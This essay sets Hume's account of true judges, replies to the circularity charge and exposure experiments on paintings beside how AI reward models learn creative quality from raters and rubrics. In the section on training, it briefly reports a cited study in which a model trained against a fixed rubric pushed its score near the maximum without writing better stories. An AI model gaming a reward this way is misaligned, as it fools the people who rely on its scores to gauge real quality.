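# Standards of taste and whether creative quality has any ground truth

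## Three accounts of creative quality and why training needs one

A standard of taste is whatever would make one judgment about a work's quality correct and another mistaken. Philosophers have argued over whether one exists since at least the eighteenth century, when David Hume (1757) and Immanuel Kant (1790) wrote the discussions that most later ones start from. People call a poem good because of how it makes them feel, and it is hard to see how a feeling could be false, yet they also argue about poems and think that some readers get them wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Judgment* (2003) places such judgments midway between claims about the external world and reports of what someone finds nice. For example, many people think that a reader who gets nothing from Shakespeare's sonnets has made an error, though nobody thinks that of a person who dislikes a certain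 wine.

The question now matters in practice because companies train language and image models on judgments of creative quality. Some tasks don't need such judgments, because a program can check each line of a formal proof, or run code against a set of tests, and return right or wrong. *StoryAlign* (2026), a paper on the automatic scoring of stories, attributes much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming to this sort of feedback, and notes that writing has no standard solution to check against. Tasks that can't be checked this way are common. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 56.4% of real use of language models is open-ended work such as creative writing, advice and brainstorming.

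The same prompt, about a woman clearing out her dead father's house, could produce two very different short stories. One is ornate and pleases at once. Nearly every sentence has an image, such as silence pooling in the hallway like honey or clocks holding their breath. The other is plain. The woman sorts tools, rings a man about the van and wraps up two mugs, two bowls and two good knives from the kitchen. The reader sees why there were two of everything only on the last page, when a stranger comes to the door and knows where the light switch is. No test suite can show which story is better, so a developer who wants to know has to ask people.

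### From votes to a score

The people the developer asks are raters, meaning anyone whose judgments of works, paid for or merely observed, are used to train or test a model. A rater usually sees two works side by side and picks one, because people find it far easier to state a preference than to give a well-calibrated score, as *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) points out. A model in training produces new stories much faster than anyone can read them, so developers train a second model, the reward model, on the raters' picks. It takes in a prompt and a story and outputs a single number, even for stories that no rater has seen.

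The usual link between picks and numbers is the Bradley–Terry formula. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to Ernst Zermelo, who introduced it in 1929 and called the numbers "playing strengths", and to Bradley and Terry, who formalized it in 1952. Each work gets a score r, and then

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose the ornate story has a score of 1 and the plain story a score of 0. The difference is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the probability is 1/1.37, or 0.73, so the formula predicts that 73 raters in 100 will pick the ornate story. Training starts from the 73 votes and searches for scores about 1 apart. The prediction depends only on the difference, so scores of 101 and 100 would give the same result. This is one reason *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, warns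 against reading a raw reward score as an absolute measure.

If 60 of 100 raters prefer the plain story to a third, comic one, the comic story scores about 0.4 below the plain story. The ornate story then leads the comic one by 1.4, so the formula predicts that it would win about 80 of 100 votes, even though nobody has compared the two.

The forecast can fail when human preferences run in a circle. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that this can happen because different attributes dominate different comparisons. Raters might go by imagery when they compare the ornate story with the plain one, by depth of feeling when they compare the plain one with the comic one, and by laughs when they compare the comic one with the ornate one. Suppose 70 of 100 raters prefer ornate to plain, 70 prefer plain to comic, and 70 prefer comic to ornate. No three scores can reproduce those votes.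 The fitting procedure gives all three stories equal scores and so predicts an even split on every pair, although the raters had a clear favourite each time.

Pukdee and colleagues prove the general result that when no single scale matches the votes, fitting the formula gives the closest approximation a single scale allows, with the most weight on the pairs that raters compared most often. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives a test for whether a single scale matches. The test takes the logarithm of votes for over votes against for each pair and adds these up around a loop of comparisons. If one scale fits, the sum is zero. In the circular case above, it is about 2.5. According to the same paper, practitioners fit the formula whether or not the votes pass this test. With ten stories, the formula has only nine free numbers to reproduce the probabilities for 45 pairs. The procedure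 produces a table of scores even when no single scale matches the votes, so the table is not evidence that quality lies on one scale.

Raters could pass this test by consistently ranking the stories by familiarity rather than quality. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* points out that a shared liking for familiar formats or concise answers also fits a single scale.

Another way to get a score is to use a rubric, a written list of criteria such as "the ending follows from what came before". A judge, now often a language model, reads the story against the list and scores it. Training then works in much the same way wherever the scores come from. The generator, the model that writes the stories, produces a batch of them on one prompt, and each story gets a score. In the version that Motwani and colleagues use, the training algorithm subtracts the batch average from each score and adjusts the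 generator to make above-average stories more likely and below-average ones less likely. It repeats this with other prompts for hundreds or thousands of steps.

Over that many steps, the generator can raise its score without improving the stories. When Motwani and colleagues trained a model against a fixed rubric, its score rose almost to the maximum, but its win rate against the untrained model, as judged by OpenAI's GPT-5.2, did not consistently improve. In their own method, a frozen copy of the original model compared stories in pairs, one criterion at a time. A new criterion was added every 100 steps, and the newest always carried half the weight. By step 1,300, the resulting stories won about 75% of the time on the same benchmark, and human evaluators preferred them to the untrained model's in 70.5% of comparisons.

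Two kinds of judge thus agree that the stories improved, which is decent evidence, though it is unclear of what. But calling the fixed-rubric run a failure assumes that GPT-5.2's picks are closer to real quality than the rubric score is. That may well be true, but we can't establish it from the two numbers alone.

### What "ground truth" can mean

Papers on training use the term "ground truth" loosely. Motwani and colleagues write that open-ended tasks have no ground truth, but they treat GPT-5.2's verdicts "as ground truth" when testing whether a model can pick out the best of its own stories. Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) write in *LitBench* that stories "lack ground truths", yet they train a reward model that matches Reddit readers' votes 78% of the time. Neither paper quite contradicts itself, because the term has several meanings. In its broad sense, ground truth is a fact that makes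 a judgment of quality correct or incorrect regardless of what a particular rater says, and very different kinds of fact could fit that definition.

On one account, the ground truth about creative quality is a fact independent of all minds. If such facts exist, the plain story could be better than the ornate one in the way that one number is larger than another, and it would stay better even if every reader who ever lived preferred the ornate one. People who say that stories lack the ground truth that proofs have usually mean ground truth in this sense.

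A fact about what certain judges would say is a weaker kind of fact. It depends on minds, but not on an actual vote. It may be true that attentive and experienced readers would prefer the plain story even if no such reader ever reads it.

The weakest of the three accounts requires only stable agreement that someone can measure. If 73 raters in 100 choose the ornate story this week, and 73 of a fresh 100 choose it next week, a developer can predict the majority's choice, and a new rater who picks the plain story departs from it. Developers can measure agreement directly from the data, so they tend to use it in place of the other two accounts. But nearly all raters would also agree about which of two stories is longer. Agreement shows that people are responding to something in common, but not whether that thing is quality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that there is no sense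 in which the majority of human beings could be wrong about food, while correctness about beauty does not depend on what most people like. If so, agreement about a story can be evidence of its quality but cannot be what makes it good.

### Three accounts and two stories

On the ideal-judge account, a work is good if suitably qualified judges would approve of it. Hume gave the best-known version and called these people "true judges." Quality still depends on feeling in this account, but most people's feelings on a given day may be a poor guide to it.

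On the audience account, a work is good for an audience if that audience actually responds well to it. There is no further question of whether the audience is right, so a story can be good for commuters and bad for subscribers to a literary quarterly.

According to the property account, a work is good because of features it has whether or not anyone responds to them, such as unity or a plot in which each event follows from the last. Readers can miss these features, and their approval is at most a sign that the features are there.

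In the example of the dead father's house, 100 raters preferred the ornate story by 73 to 27. On the audience account, that makes it the better story for those raters, but it doesn't settle which is better for anyone else. Nathan Lambert, who trains language models, argues in Interconnects' *Why AI writing is mid* that good writing often takes longer to process, and that people who create training data are often paid per item, which gives them a subtle incentive to move on from anything rich or complex. Hurried raters are a different audience from people who sit down with a story in the evening, and the audience account doesn't justify inferring one group's preferences from the other's.

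Qualified judges would probably prefer the plain story. In Astral Codex Ten's *Nostalgebraist's Hydrogen Jukeboxes*, Scott Alexander discusses the fiction of R1, a model from early 2025, and borrows the term "eyeball kick" for a flashy turn of phrase that wows a reader for half a second. Such phrases take little effort to write and work well on untrained readers, but they grate on anyone who has met them a hundred times, as a widely read judge has. Alexander doubts that this makes the judge right. His small daughter gets more joy from a song about a train than he can remember getting from anything, and he asks why an expert's weariness should count against a pleasure that other people still have. Long exposure might sharpen a reader's perception, or it might only wear out the reader's capacity to enjoy such phrases. The ideal-judge account depends on it sharpening perception.

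On the property account, which story is better depends on which properties count. If unity matters most, the plain story is better, because its two mugs have a purpose on the last page, while the honey in the ornate story never acquires one. If vividness and density of imagery matter most, the ornate story is better, even if every critic prefers the plain one. Whoever draws up the list of properties has to defend it without appealing to what readers enjoy or critics admire, or the account becomes one of its rivals. For some pairs, there may be no answer as to which work is better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows for this when two works are very different, and a believer in aesthetic properties could say the same of these two stories.

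A reward model gives each story a number regardless. Suppose the developer also asks 100 experienced readers, and only 25 of them pick the ornate story. Trained on the first group's votes, the model would score the ornate story 1 point higher than the other story; trained on the experienced readers' votes, it would score it about 1.1 points lower. Pooling all 200 votes gives the ornate story 98, which makes the two stories practically equal, an opinion that neither group holds. Keeping only the experienced readers' votes would avoid this, but the developer needs a reason to do so. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) offers the reason that preferences from non-experts cannot certify expert quality. The paper also reports that off-the-shelf AI judges undervalue expert human writing relative to fluent model prose, and warns that training on such a signal would teach a model to write worse. This warning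 takes the experts' writing as the standard, and a defender of the audience account could ask whether anyone other than the experts would be worse off.

AI developers in 2026 are making such choices, whether or not they describe them that way. *Why We Like Things*, by the writer Celine Nguyen, quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, calling taste "a new core skill". It contrasts this with the literary scholar Leif Weatherby's point that language models already have judgments of taste built into them, from literary criticism to raters' scores. Fast Company's *The remarkably human task of giving AI ‘good enough’ taste* describes how companies add more of these judgments to models. Surge, which helps the leading laboratories refine their models, has poets compare AI-written poems side by side and comment on them. The design company Figma collects examples of "great" and "good" work from its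 own designers. Contra Labs connects developers with designers, writers and video editors, who can earn roughly $50 to $250 an hour for this work.

Hiring poets makes most sense under something like the ideal-judge account, with working professionals standing in for the ideal judges. Pickford, a startup in the same article, comes close to the audience account by making films whose story changes with the audience's response during the screening. Scoring by rubric is closer to the property account, at least when the criteria name features of the text. In practice the approaches mix. Nick Heiner of Surge told Fast Company that the outcome depends on the taste of both the experts and the staff who lead the data production. Those staff can decide, among other things, whose choices carry more weight.

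## Hume's true judges and the charge of circularity

A developer who gives some raters' choices more weight than others' needs a reason, and the best-known one comes from an essay that David Hume wrote in some haste. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics*, Hume had taken two essays, on suicide and on the immortality of the soul, out of a planned book. The publisher told him that the remainder was too slim to print, bind and sell, so he wrote a new essay to fill it out. He made corrections over the next twenty years, mostly to the punctuation, but never changed the argument.

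### The argument of the essay

Hume begins *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757) by claiming that people disagree about taste even more than they seem to. Everyone praises elegance in writing and condemns affectation, because the words themselves express praise and blame. But when critics judge a particular poem, they stop agreeing, and it turns out that they meant different things by "elegance".

One view is that taste has no standard because feelings, unlike opinions, aren't about anything outside themselves. Out of a thousand different opinions on one question of fact, only one can be true, but if a thousand readers have a thousand different feelings about a poem, none of them is mistaken. On this view, beauty exists only in readers' minds. Hume accepts much of this, and he never takes back the claim that beauty belongs to sentiment, his word for feelings of approval and dislike, and not to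 objects.

But Hume thinks nobody really believes all tastes are equal. He says that anyone who called John Ogilby, a minor seventeenth-century poet and translator, the equal of John Milton would seem as absurd as someone who said a molehill was as high as Tenerife. In his view, people accept that there is no disputing about taste only when two works are close in quality. He also calls it equally absurd to rank John Bunyan with the essayist Joseph Addison, but that example is less convincing now, because Bunyan probably has more readers today.

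Hume then looks for works on which people do agree. Homer pleased readers in Athens and Rome two thousand years earlier and still pleased readers in Paris and London in Hume's day. A bad poet may be popular for a while because of authority or prejudice, but foreigners and later generations see the faults. Hume infers that certain qualities naturally please the human mind and others displease it. If a naturally pleasing quality fails to please someone, he thinks something is wrong with that person, as when a man with a fever can't judge flavours.

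Most people, on this view, judge under some defect or other. A true judge needs five qualities:

- Delicacy is the ability to notice every ingredient of a work, even a faint one or one mixed up with others.
- Practice in an art makes a judge's feelings about it clearer. It includes going back to the same work, because on a first reading a "flutter or hurry of thought" hides how the parts relate.
- Comparison teaches how much praise a work deserves. Somebody who has only ever seen crude paintings will admire a crude painting.
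- Freedom from prejudice means setting aside any friendship or quarrel with the author, and taking up the position of the audience for whom the author made the work.
- Good sense keeps prejudice in check. A judge also needs it to hold the parts of a long work together, to see what the work is for, and to tell whether the characters reason and act as such people would.

Few people have all five. The joint verdict of those who do is, for Hume, "the true standard of taste and beauty".

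Hume would probably have distrusted the ornate story about the dead father's house. He describes a "florid and superficial" beauty that pleases at first but soon palls, because readers find that it doesn't fit with a just expression of reason or passion. This partly answers Scott Alexander's question about why an expert's weariness should count. The expert may have found out that the honey in the hallway has nothing to do with anything else in the story. Experiments on exposure could test whether weariness usually comes from such discoveries.

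### What the key proves

Hume explains delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two kinsmen of Sancho Panza taste wine from a cask. Both say it is good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a taste of iron. Everybody laughs at them until the cask is emptied and an old key on a leather thong turns up at the bottom.

The key proves that the cask contained iron and leather and that the kinsmen could taste them, but not that the wine was good or that a trace of iron makes a wine worse. The parable can leave out those questions because nobody in it disagrees about them, but they are usually the whole dispute over a story or a poem. Suppose a reader complains that the ornate story uses the word "silence" eleven times. A word count could show that the reader was right and had been paying attention, but another reader could accept the count and enjoy the repetition. Windsor (2023),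 in *Not Circular*, also finds that nothing in the parable links tasting the leather with judging the quality of the wine.

Hume also changed the story. MacLachlan (1986), in *Hume and the Standard of Taste*, points out that in Cervantes's version one man only touches the wine with the tip of his tongue, the other merely sniffs it, and nobody ridicules them. Hume added the laughing crowd, which makes the story about a discerning minority and a dull majority. Shelley (1994), in *Hume's Double Standard of Taste*, notices that Cervantes's tasters simply name a flavour, whereas each of Hume's says the wine would be good but for the flavour he names. Each misses what the other tasted, so each verdict is partly wrong. Hume defines delicacy as letting nothing escape, so even these two tasters lack it.

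Hume compares the key to the general rules of art, which are observations of what has pleased people in all countries and ages. If a critic can't feel that a passage is bad, an opponent can state a rule, show him other works where he does feel its effect, and then show that the same rule applies to the passage. The critic must then conclude that the fault is in himself.

MacLachlan objects that Hume's argument reverses the story. In the story, a fact proved the kinsmen right against the majority. But a rule of art records what people in general already like, so Hume uses it to correct a dissenter. MacLachlan allows that a lone critic could also appeal to a rule, though even that appeal would depend on the general response.

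### The circle and the replies to it

If we pick out good judges by their liking for good works, and good works by the liking of good judges, we learn nothing about either. Kivy (1967), in *Hume's Standard of Taste*, sets out the charge in three steps, which come to this:

1. A good work is one that good critics approve of.
2. A good critic is one who has the five qualities.
3. A critic who has the five qualities is one who approves of good works.

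A developer would make the same circular argument if it hired only critics who liked the stories it already thought good, then cited their votes as evidence that the stories were good.

Kivy replies by taking the qualities one at a time, since Hume's account is circular only if approving of good works is the only sign that somebody has them. Good sense shows in any kind of reasoning, and fairness shows in moral disputes as well as in criticism. For delicacy, Kivy turns to a 1741 essay in which Hume connects delicacy of taste with delicacy of passion, a tendency to respond strongly to the events of life. We could then look for delicate critics by watching how people react to those events. Kivy thinks that practice and comparison remain circular, because Hume describes them as contemplating kinds of beauty and comparing degrees of excellence. We'd have to know what was beautiful before we could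 tell whether a critic had practised on it.

Windsor nearly reverses this list. Practice and comparison don't make the account circular, because a judge needs experience of bad works too. Somebody who had only read great novels couldn't say how bad a poor one was. A judge needs experience of enough works of enough different kinds, and we can check that without ranking any of them.

The charge of circularity, however, is a bigger problem for delicacy than Kivy thought. Windsor raises two objections, and both seem right. First, Hume recommends cultivating a delicate taste as a remedy for delicate passions, which suggests that people with the passions often lack the taste. A person who weeps easily, for example, may have a poor ear for verse. Second, a delicate judge notices the qualities that are apt to please or displease, and nobody can say which qualities these are without relying on someone's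 taste.

As Windsor reports, Jeffrey Wieand's *Hume's two standards of taste* offers a more general defence. Even if we can't identify the true judges without knowing which works are good, their verdicts might still make some works beautiful and others not. The circularity would then affect how we identify the judges, not what makes works good. This distinction is sound, and it means the ideal-judge account could be true even if nobody could ever apply it. Windsor answers that such a standard would be useless in practice, which Wieand admits, and that Hume can't accept it. Hume holds that every idea must come from experience, so if no experience could ever pick out a true judge, we'd have no reason to believe in the standard. This second objection applies only to people who share Hume's theory of ideas, but the first is serious enough for anyone who has to choose raters.

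Kwok (2014), in *Reading Hume's 'Of the Standard of Taste'*, rejects the first of Kivy's three steps. Good critics do approve of good works, but Hume never defines good works by that approval. On Kwok's reading, beauty is whatever pleases according to the original principles of the human mind, and critics merely detect it. This removes the circle from the definition. But Kwok also says we have no direct access to those principles, so we still need a way to tell whose pleasure follows them.

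Windsor's own answer is that we can identify true judges by using the test of time, meaning lasting approval across ages and cultures. We start with works that people have admired for centuries in many places, which we can list without knowing who the true judges are. We study these works to find out what pleases and displeases, and state the results as rules of art. We then look for people who can spot, in other works, merits and faults that the rules confirm and that most people miss. Those people have delicacy, and if they also have the other four qualities of a true judge, they can judge works too new to have faced the test of time.

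Liking the masterpieces isn't enough to identify a true judge, because nearly everyone likes them. Windsor imagines two visitors to the National Gallery in London arguing about Caravaggio's *The Supper at Emmaus*. One points out that a disciple's hand, stretching away from the viewer, is too large. The other hadn't noticed, and admits it. This one case is weak evidence that the first visitor has more delicate taste, since a rule about proportion that holds for an Italian baroque painting may not hold for a cubist one. A whole afternoon of such cases would be better evidence.

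This removes the logical circle, but it is less clear whether it gives independent evidence. Caravaggio fell out of favour in the mid-seventeenth century and recovered only in the early twentieth, and Windsor notes that the usual account credits the critic Roberto Longhi with the rediscovery. Windsor thinks it doesn't matter who starts the approval, provided it becomes general and lasts. But Hume thinks people of delicate taste have this kind of influence all the time. They point out a fine stroke, others learn to enjoy it, and each convert wins over more people. Shelley takes this to be Hume's explanation of how any work gains universal approval. If so, the list of admired works partly reflects what earlier critics liked, and a new critic who passes the test may only have absorbed their tradition.

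Delicacy therefore remains the most open of the five qualities to the charge of circularity, because the evidence for it can be no better than the list of works and the rules we draw from that list. The others have a milder problem. Kivy imagines Smith defending a poem by citing a critic, and Jones replying that the critic lacks good sense. "Good sense" praises as well as describes, so Smith and Jones are now arguing about the critic instead of the poem, and they could keep replacing one dispute with another forever. Windsor fairly replies that we can check someone's reasoning against the facts, but this doesn't show that good reasoners are good judges of art.

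Hume says that all mankind will agree that a true judge is valuable. Windsor doubts this because drunk people may be the best audience for some dance music, and the art critic Clement Greenberg was famous for judging paintings without practising with them first. The philosopher Jerrold Levinson has asked why, even if everyone did agree, a person who isn't a true judge should care what true judges like.

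### Rules or verdicts

If we use the rules of art to certify the judges, it's odd that Hume doesn't make the rules the standard. He wavers when he defines the standard, saying that we look for "a rule" to reconcile people's feelings, or "at least, a decision" in favour of one feeling and against another. Choosing between rules and judges is rather like a developer's choice between a rubric and a panel of raters.

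Hume's treatment of Ludovico Ariosto, the sixteenth-century Italian poet, shows why he might hesitate. Ariosto's stories are improbable and incoherent, they mix the comic with the serious, and he keeps interrupting them. Hume says people enjoy him anyway because his clear expression, invention and pictures of passion outweigh these faults. If readers took pleasure in the supposed faults themselves, Hume argues, they wouldn't be faults, and critics would have to give up the rule that says they are. So a rule has authority only as long as it matches what pleases.

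But it is hard to tell which features of a poem produce the pleasure. A defender of the rule can always say that readers like Ariosto despite his interruptions, and an opponent can say that they like him because of them. Hume suggests looking at qualities "presented singly and in a high degree", but Shelley observes that Hume never tries this. Hume also states hardly any rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Timothy Costelloe extracted three from Hume's remarks on poetry: depicting what is familiar or at least plausible, keeping the associations of ideas coherent, and preferring simplicity to excessive ornament. Ariosto breaks at least the first two. The third would favour the plain story over the ornate one.

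Wieand concludes that the rules are the real standard, because judges can be wrong, and that verdicts are a practical guide to the rules. Windsor objects that we can't use the judges to find the rules if we need the rules to find the judges. Shelley thinks Hume would prefer rules, since one rule can settle many disputes and one verdict settles only one, but has more confidence in verdicts, because he can describe a true judge but can't state the rules. Windsor disagrees, arguing that Hume can't be more confident in the judges than in the rules that identify them, but that he has a different reason to prefer verdicts, which is that a rule picks out a single merit or fault and doesn't determine how good the whole work is. Windsor's account fits the case of Ariosto better, because someone has to weigh the interruptions against the invention, and none of the three rules determines how to do that.

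Shelley argues that if the joint verdict is the standard, true judges can never be wrong, but every real critic can be. If the judges are instead ideal, we can't consult them. Kwok accepts that they are ideal, and says we conceive of them by seeing critics improve with practice and comparison and imagining that improvement continued until no more is possible. Hume might not have minded much, because he writes that it is enough for his purpose to have proved that people's tastes are not "upon an equal footing", which requires only that some judges be better than others.

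### Disagreements that Hume allows

Hume expects even good judges to disagree sometimes through no fault of their own, partly because their temperaments differ. A man may love Ovid, with his amorous and tender images, at twenty, Horace at forty, and perhaps the historian Tacitus at fifty. Hume thinks we choose authors as we choose friends, because they resemble us. He calls such preferences "innocent and unavoidable" and says no standard can decide between them.

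Hume says that some readers have an ear for conciseness and others delight in rich and copious expression. So the 73 raters who picked the ornate story may have fallen for a florid beauty that will soon pall, or they may have a blameless liking for ornament. The votes would look the same either way. One could ask the raters to read both stories again a month later. If Hume is right, only those who had fallen for the florid beauty would tend to change their minds.

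Hume limits this tolerance. Temperament changes how much we like a work, but doesn't "confound all the boundaries of beauty and deformity". It can excuse a preference for Ovid over Tacitus, but not for Ogilby over Milton, and a critic who condemns every style except one is still wrong. But temperament could account for much of the ranking among good works.

Shelley thinks this is why Hume asks for a *joint* verdict. If one true judge agrees with a reader, they may only share a temperament. Each further judge who agrees makes this less likely, while a single dissenting true judge would show that the difference was blameless. But the agreement means much less if the judges resemble one another, since a panel of forty-year-olds might all choose Horace because of their age.

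The other source of variation in taste is the manners of an age. People prefer characters who live as they do, and it takes some effort to enjoy ancient poems in which princesses fetch water from the spring. French and English audiences don't like the comedies by Terence and Machiavelli in which the heroine never appears on stage. A learned reader can make allowances that an ordinary audience can't. Hume says that innocent customs like these are no fault in a work, and that a critic who is shocked by them shows false delicacy.

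Hume is much stricter about morals. He thinks a poem is worse if it describes vicious behaviour without condemning it, and that even Homer loses some merit this way. He says he can't enter into such feelings, and that it wouldn't be proper to. He excuses mistaken religious beliefs until they turn into bigotry or superstition, and he faults two French tragedies he otherwise admires for this, Corneille's *Polyeucte* and Racine's *Athalie*.

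Winegar (2011), in *Good Sense, Art, and Morality in Hume’s ‘Of the Standard of Taste’*, describes the apparent contradiction that a true judge is supposed to take the standpoint of the intended audience but also refuse vicious sentiments that audience may have shared. Kwok tries to explain the refusal through Hume's theory of sympathy. We may know that an audience enjoyed a cruel scene, but our own habits of mind connect the cruelty only with pain, so we can't feel the enjoyment. Kwok admits that this doesn't explain why a critic couldn't correct the verdict to allow for the audience's enjoyment, as critics do for differences of custom.

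Hume's strictness allows more disagreement than he seems to notice. Critics from ages with different morals would judge the *Iliad* differently, and by Hume's account each would be right not to change their judgment. Yet Homer is his main example of a poet whom every age admires.

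## The test of time and the authority of critics

Windsor's method of finding true judges begins with works that people have admired for centuries. It works only if long admiration is evidence of quality, but people may like famous works because they have seen them so often. Psychologists call this the mere exposure effect. People tend to like something more after repeated contact with it, even if it is a polygon or a nonsense word, and whether or not they remember seeing it. A painting could therefore pass the test of time because publishers kept reproducing it.

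### Caillebotte's pictures

The psychologist James Cutting (2003) looked for this effect in *Gustave Caillebotte, French Impressionism, and Mere Exposure*. Caillebotte, a wealthy painter, bought pictures from Monet, Renoir, Degas and other friends, and left his collection to the French state when he died in 1894. The state took about half after negotiations that lasted years, partly because nowhere in Paris was seemingly big enough to hang it all. The works that now belong to the Musée d'Orsay appear in books about five times as often as the rest of the collection.

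Cutting paired each of 66 pictures from the collection with another by the same painter, similar in date, style and subject. He and an assistant spent 20 months searching Cornell University's libraries and found 4,232 reproductions of the 132 pictures in 980 books. Renoir's *Bal du Moulin de la Galette* appeared 282 times and a few pictures only twice. Cutting used these counts to estimate how often an ordinary person would have seen each picture. He showed the pairs to several groups and asked which picture they liked better.

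| Viewers | Pairs | Choices for the more often reproduced picture |
|---|---|---|
| 166 undergraduates | 66 | 59% |
| 19 academics and graduate students | 25 | 57% |
| 63 children aged 6 to 9 | 24 | 51% |
| 112 undergraduates, a year after the first group | 25 | 58% |
| 116 undergraduates who had seen the rarer pictures in class | 51 | 48% |

The first group claimed to recognize fewer than 3% of the images. Students who had taken art history favoured the more common pictures no more than other students did. The preference grew with the gap in the counts, and the gap accounted for about 30% of the variation between pairs.

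But better pictures might get reproduced more. Cutting answers that the children, who had seen few Impressionist paintings, showed no preference for the famous ones. Their choices weren't random, since the age groups agreed well with one another and seemed to like bright colours. Still, this result fits both explanations, because Hume would expect six-year-olds without practice to miss the merits of a Degas.

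The classroom experiment is stronger evidence. At the start of 21 lectures, Cutting showed his students a dozen or so pictures for about two seconds each, without comment. Over the term he showed the less reproduced picture of each pair four times and the more reproduced one once. At the end, students chose the more reproduced picture 48% of the time, compared with 57% for the same pairs in the first group. Quality can't explain the change, because the pictures were the same. Cutting compared two classes taught two years apart instead of dividing one class at random, so some other difference between the classes may have contributed. But preference shifted toward the less reproduced picture in 41 of 50 pairs.

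A shift of nine percentage points is large for six extra seconds of looking, but it is a shift between similar paintings, such as two Monets of the same railway station. It doesn't show whether exposure could make anybody prefer Ogilby to Milton, and Cutting never claimed that it could. He assumes that the works in the canon (the works a culture holds in highest esteem) deserve their place, and that many others are equally deserving but missed out through historical accident. In *Mere Exposure and Aesthetic Realism*, a reply to the philosopher Bence Nanay, he names exposure as only one of six forces that make and maintain a canon. The others include early purchases by collectors, bequests to museums and publicity. He left quality out of his theory because he had no idea how to measure it.

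If Cutting is right, the test of time seldom lets in bad works, but it leaves out good ones much more often. Survival is then fair evidence that a work is good, while obscurity is poor evidence that it is bad. This is enough for Windsor, who needs a list of good works but not a complete one, though it doesn't justify using fame to rank the works on the list.

*The Arbitrariness of Aesthetic Judgment* describes an experiment on pop music by Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts that supports the same conclusion. More than 14,000 people could listen to songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some chose without knowing what anyone else had done. The rest were split into eight separate groups and could see how often their group had downloaded each song. Different songs topped the chart in different groups. The songs that did best among the independent listeners never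 did very badly in any group, and those that did worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. The independent listeners' choices are only another measure of popularity, but comparing them with the groups' choices shows how much of a hit's success can be luck.

### Millais and Kinkade

All of Cutting's pictures were by admired painters, so he couldn't find out how exposure affects people's liking for bad art. Meskin, Phelan and colleagues (2013) tried to find out in *Mere Exposure to Bad Art*. They suspected that repeated viewing helps people see what is in a painting. If so, it should make them like good paintings more and bad ones less.

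They chose paintings by Thomas Kinkade, an American known as the "Painter of Light" whom critics despised, as the bad art. The good art was a set of little-known landscapes by the Victorian painter John Everett Millais, with roughly similar subjects and colours. According to the press release *University of Tennessee lecturer investigates response to 'bad' art* (2013), 57 students saw the paintings in class over seven weeks, some paintings more often than others, and then rated all 60 on a 10-point scale. The University of Leeds release *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it* gives the total as over 100 Leeds students, including a control group that saw the paintings only when rating them.

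Students who had seen Kinkade's paintings repeatedly rated them 4.92 on average, compared with 5.8 in the control group, a statistically significant difference. Millais's average was higher among students who had seen his paintings repeatedly, at 5.67 compared with 5.22, but that difference was small enough to be chance. The Leeds press release nevertheless said that people had come to like his paintings more.

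These averages seem to show Hume's florid beauty that pleases at first and soon palls, since Kinkade started ahead of Millais and finished behind. But the claim that exposure affects good and bad art differently depends on the difference between Kinkade's fall of 0.88 and Millais's rise of 0.45, and *The Arbitrariness of Aesthetic Judgment* reports that this difference wasn't significant. A second analysis didn't support this claim either. Students who saw the paintings in class rated those they had seen five times lower than those they had seen once, for both painters, though again only the result for Kinkade was significant. Even after that exposure, their average rating for Kinkade was near the middle of the scale, so they hadn't come to dislike him.

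Comparing one good painter with one bad one is enough to refute the view that exposure always increases liking, but it can't show that Kinkade's ratings fell *because* his paintings are bad. He differs from Millais in period, nationality and style, and any of those differences might matter. Also, 48 of the 60 paintings were Kinkade's and only 12 were Millais's, so the students may simply have tired of Kinkade. Cutting says the experiment needed at least two bad painters with similar results and two good ones with a different result, all from the same period. He does accept that exposure might work differently for bad art.

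Aaron Meskin, the lead author, compares the Kinkades to a badly made ale that reveals its faults only after a few drinks. His comparison suggests that viewers grow weary of the paintings because they find faults in them, not merely because of repetition. The ratings can't confirm this, because they record how much students liked each painting, not what they noticed in it. An experimenter could test it by asking students to name a painting's faults after one viewing and again after five.

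*How do you know if 'bad' art really is bad?*, a later article by Meskin, Moore and colleagues, turned their result into a rough test. If people like a work less the more they see it, it is probably bad, and if they like it more, it probably isn't. For planned online follow-ups with other artists, they considered using Armen Eloyan, whose paintings one critic had described in terms of "juvenile impulsiveness". But as they kept looking at the paintings, they began to find some of them smart and funny. They dropped Eloyan from the study, reasoning that if his work were bad, they should have started to like it less.

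The researchers deserve credit for telling this story, because it reveals a problem with the test. Eloyan was a possible counterexample, a painter who looked bad and became more likeable with exposure. If researchers remove such painters before the experiment starts, the remaining bad art will tend to confirm the theory. They could have had critics who didn't know the hypothesis fix the list of bad painters in advance, and kept Eloyan on it whatever happened. Cutting's main finding has a better record, since he replicated it with two more groups of adults. Meskin has since described his own result more cautiously, writing in *Bad Art* only that exposure to bad art "may decrease" liking for it.

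### Why follow the critics

Even if we can find the ideal critics, and the works they admire really are good, Levinson's question remains of why anyone who enjoys other things should care. He called it "the real problem" in the title of a 2002 paper on Hume. As Riggle (2013), in *Levinson on the Aesthetic Ideal*, outlines the view, a work's value lies in its capacity to give ideal critics experiences that are rewarding in themselves. Levinson's answer to the problem comes to roughly this:

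1. Masterpieces have passed the test of time, which is evidence that they can give people unusually rewarding experiences.
2. Ideal critics are people whose taste allows them to appreciate masterpieces fully.
3. People who can do this are good guides to which other works can give rewarding experiences.
4. Anyone who seeks aesthetic value has a reason to want such experiences.
5. Such people therefore have a reason to try what ideal critics recommend, and to develop their own taste in the same direction.

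Cutting's results do only limited damage to the first premise, for the reason that helps Windsor, because Levinson needs the famous works to be good but can allow for good works that never became famous. The third premise is less secure, since a critic who gets everything there is to get from Homer might be a poor guide to comic novels or dance music. The premise is more plausible for works that resemble the masterpieces.

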